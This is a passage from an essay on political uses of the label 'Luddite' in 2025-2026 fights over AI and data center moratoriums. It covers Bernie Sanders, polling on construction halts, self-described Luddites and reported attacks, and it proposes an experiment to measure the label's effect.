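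The harm a rule does also depends on what it delays. New York's moratorium on AI in classrooms is unlikely to delay a cancer drug, whereas a worldwide halt to training more powerful models might. Andreessen's charge therefore applies much more strongly to the halt than to the classroom rule, but opponents can call both Luddite.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used the word very broadly. It gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The best known were Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who later founded an AI company. The other nominees that year included states that had restricted automatic license plate readers, so ITIF treated worries about police surveillance and human extinction as the same failing. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Hawking nor Musk was personally a Luddite, but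 said they had encouraged a neo-Luddite impulse in society.

More recently, people have applied the word to forecasts. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, said in 2026 that the belief that AI will destroy jobs "is a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day", according to NPR. That standard would make a Luddite of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has speculated that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. But a forecaster's opinion of machines has no bearing on whether a forecast of job losses comes true.

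### The reaction to Sanders's moratorium

Bernie Sanders endorsed a national halt to data center construction on December 16, 2025 (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Critics quickly cast his position as backward-looking. In a syndicated column, Lowry called his opposition to AI "troglodyte". A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute had already dismissed a Senate report from Sanders's side on AI and jobs as "Luddite legerdemain". Early in 2026, the editorial board of *The Washington Post* called the moratorium Sanders's worst idea yet and wrote that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good" (quoted in Nichols).

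Sanders replied, "I am not a Luddite." He also attacked the newspaper's motives, because its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which planned to invest $200 billion in AI and robotics. "What a surprise," he said, according to Common Dreams. His reply dealt effectively with the insult, but it didn't answer the editorial's argument, since a newspaper can be right about something in which it has a financial interest.

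On February 23, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in the city, Sanders said in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had considered his proposal "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea", and added, "Well, not anymore." He was largely right. By late May, Clark and colleagues counted more than 50 American counties with bans, nearly all of them temporary. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had said in the spring that data centers were a matter for local governments, but on July 14 she signed an executive order that stopped environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

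Three days later, the Washington Examiner published *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (2026), which reported that even Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wanted to ban new data centers in rural areas.

So the label did not stop the idea from spreading. It may have had more effect on the possible presidential candidates who declined in August to back Sanders's call to halt AI itself. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that only one of them answered the question directly and about half did not reply. The article also referred in passing to Sanders's "neo-Luddite position," as if the term were neutral.

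The candidates had other reasons to be careful, including competition with China and the money that AI companies were spending on elections, so their silence should not be attributed to the word "Luddite". Sanders's opponents had also called him a Luddite over data centers, yet politicians of both parties moved toward his position on that issue. The most likely reason for the difference is that voters could blame a data center for their electricity bills, while a halt to AI itself was a bigger and less familiar demand.

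By the end of November, some of Sanders's opponents had found a better argument. In *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, Bolt (2026) wrote for the conservative site Townhall that Sanders had acknowledged the ban's economic risk and blamed the technology companies for it. Economists can estimate how likely a recession is and how bad it would be, so both sides can argue over those estimates.

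### What voters were asked

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data center rose from 49% to 61% in the four months to the summer of 2026, while the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years stayed at about 39%. If fear of technology were driving the opposition, that share should have risen too.

Support for a moratorium depended heavily on the question. When Clark and colleagues asked about a national ban in March, the most common answer was "not sure". Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*, from May, found that majorities of both parties supported a halt. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a third poll in June. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from July, differed from the others because it offered voters an alternative.

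| Poll, 2026 | What people were choosing | For a halt | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Whether to support a national ban on data centers | 35% | 20% opposed, 45% not sure |
| May | Whether to support a nationwide halt to new construction | 66% of Democrats, 55% of Republicans | 19% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans opposed |
| June | Whether to support a moratorium on new data centers | 49% | 16% opposed, 27% neither |
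| July | "Clear rules" or "a moratorium halting the construction of all new data centers" | 23% | 57% for rules, 9% neither, 12% not sure |

ARI is an advocacy group that favors regulating AI, and its wording made the rules more appealing. It described them as "transparency, community input, and protections against higher bills", which few people would oppose, but didn't describe the moratorium's benefits. Even so, the gap between its result and the others is large enough to suggest that many people who support a halt would accept conditions instead. In the same poll, 58% would allow a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for the power equipment it needed and went through a public review, while 24% would still stop it.

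The same survey can produce different headlines depending on which answers are combined. ARI announced that 71% of voters wanted stronger rules or limits on construction, adding the 29% who thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits to the 42% who saw benefits but wanted stronger rules. Someone in the industry could add that 42% to the 14% who simply supported construction and announce that 56% of voters saw benefits. Both sums would be accurate, but anyone who sorts the public into Luddites and supporters of progress has to put the 42% in one group or the other.

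People can also want both a halt and rules. In an Oregon poll reported by OPB (2026), 66% of voters supported a temporary block on AI data centers, and 89% wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models. Some people had not thought the matter through. About a tenth of the people Clark and colleagues surveyed supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county.

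Offers from companies seem to change some minds about data centers. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay for electricity and reduce local environmental damage. But when the think tank Third Way asked voters in March about new data centers whose developers would reimburse communities for water and electricity, 43% supported them and 41% still opposed them.

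### People who call themselves Luddites

Merchant calls himself a Luddite, and several writers and artists have joined him in defending the name. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow argued in 2022 that using it to mean "technophobe" libeled the original Luddites. The illustrator Molly Crabapple, who helped organize a letter urging publishers to restrict AI-generated pictures, said that bosses had invented the stereotype of the stupid worker who smashes machines. These people use the word to say that the argument is about who controls the technology.

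Others use the word in something closer to its popular sense. Students have formed Luddite clubs on American campuses, and NPR reports that many members are giving up smartphones and worry about social media's effect on mental health. In June 2026, anonymous activists in New York began a series of events without social media, which they called the "Summer of Ludd". *The Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", according to Northeastern Global News.

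A student who gives up her phone may have excellent reasons, but she is making a choice about her own life and doesn't need an employer to concede anything. The knitters wanted better terms for working on their frames, and would have gained nothing by giving up the frames. The clubs may also make Merchant's argument harder to win, because readers who learn the word "Luddite" from people avoiding their phones will reasonably conclude that Luddites avoid technology.

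It is hard to tell whether the name helps. It attracts journalists, who like a historical story, and it takes away an opponent's favorite insult. But the person using it usually has to explain the history first. NPR's report spends much of its length explaining what the first Luddites wanted, and it still says they smashed "automated power looms", which is not what happened in Nottinghamshire. The need to explain is less of a problem for Merchant, who writes for people willing to read a book on the subject. Sanders had a few seconds on the news and chose to deny being a Luddite. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* praised him as a leader who wasn't afraid of being portrayed as a Luddite, which doesn't mean he wanted to be one.

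### Attacks on people and property

Anyone who adopts the name also takes on its association with destroying machines. Nichols thinks the Luddites' decision to destroy machines arguably has "scant relevance" today, but a few people have been violent. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, crowds burned several of Waymo's driverless taxis. As with the Lancashire crowds of 1812, it is hard to know how much they were protesting against the machines themselves.

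In April 2026, somebody fired more than a dozen shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". Later that week, according to police, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt in either attack. The attacks resemble the shootings of William Trentham and William Horsfall more than the breaking of frames, because they targeted people.

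People who use "Luddite" as an insult have mostly aimed it at arguments, not at violence. In 1812 a magistrate who called a man a Luddite was accusing him of a crime, but a senator can now be called one for calling for a moratorium. Friedberg used the word for a prediction about jobs, and the *Post* used it for a proposal that Congress could debate and reject. When NPR explained the word in June, it illustrated the backlash against AI with New York's data center legislation and with graduates booing commencement speakers, and did not mention either shooting or firebombing.

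### Discredit, false choices and forgotten terms

Calling a speaker a "Luddite" could make people trust the speaker less, or persuade them that they must either accept a technology or reject it. It could also draw attention away from the terms on which they might accept it.

There is little sign that being called a Luddite discredited Sanders with the public. Murphy's disclaimer suggests that politicians still fear the label, and this fear may matter more than the insult. If a senator drops a proposal because he expects to be called a Luddite, the public won't hear it, and polls won't measure the effect.

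The all-or-nothing choice is clearest in a lecture by the investor Peter Thiel, quoted by NBC News, in which he said that today "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". This leaves no place for someone who wants to stop one kind of research, or to stop it for a year. Supporters of a moratorium can also narrow the choice by offering only a halt, and the polls suggest that this works in their favor. About half of the public will support a halt when it is the only restriction offered, but less than a quarter chose it over rules in the July poll. A company that convinces voters they must choose between a halt and no restrictions may therefore get the moratorium it was trying to avoid.

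Forgetting the terms can do just as much harm. In UnHerd (2026), Michael Lind wrote that the "anti-development Left" believes that technological civilization is bad and nature is good. If most opponents believed this, a developer would gain nothing by offering to pay for power lines. Some surely do, but a developer who assumes they all do may never make an offer that many would have accepted. Lord Liverpool made a similar mistake in July 1812, when he defended machinery against a bill about pay and quality.

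The word does not always have this effect. The Washington Examiner put "Luddites" in its headline but still argued at length about the terms for building data centers. It said that electricity prices in Virginia, where data centers use more energy than in any other state, had risen only as fast as the national average, and that data centers use less water than golf courses. It also said that a community should be free to refuse a data center. Readers could check these claims, although the article ended by treating the opponents as the same people who had fought pipelines and fracking.

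No published experiment seems to have tested the word "Luddite", and related research gives mixed results. The psychologist Michael Wood reported in 2016 that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people less likely to believe it. But in 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people were less willing to associate with activists who fitted a negative stereotype, or to follow their recommendations.

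A suitable experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could show people a short news story about a senator who proposes a one-year pause on data centers, and randomly assign them to one of four versions:

- The story contains no criticism of the proposal.
- An opponent says that the pause would cost jobs and tax revenue.
- The opponent makes the same argument and calls the senator a Luddite.
- The opponent makes the same argument and calls the senator reckless.

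Participants would rate the senator's honesty and competence, and separately say whether they supported the pause. Comparing responses to the last two versions would show whether "Luddite" has an effect that another insult would not. To test whether people saw a false choice between building and banning, the researchers could ask what else the government might do and count the answers other than "build" or "ban". To test whether people had stopped paying attention to the terms, they could offer a choice between two articles to read next, one on who pays for the electricity and one on whether AI is good for humanity.

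The effects would probably be small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 1,570 people per version, or nearly 6,300 in all. The researchers should also run it on legislators' staff, asking them which proposals they would advise a senator to drop, because the word may have most of its effect before the senator speaks.
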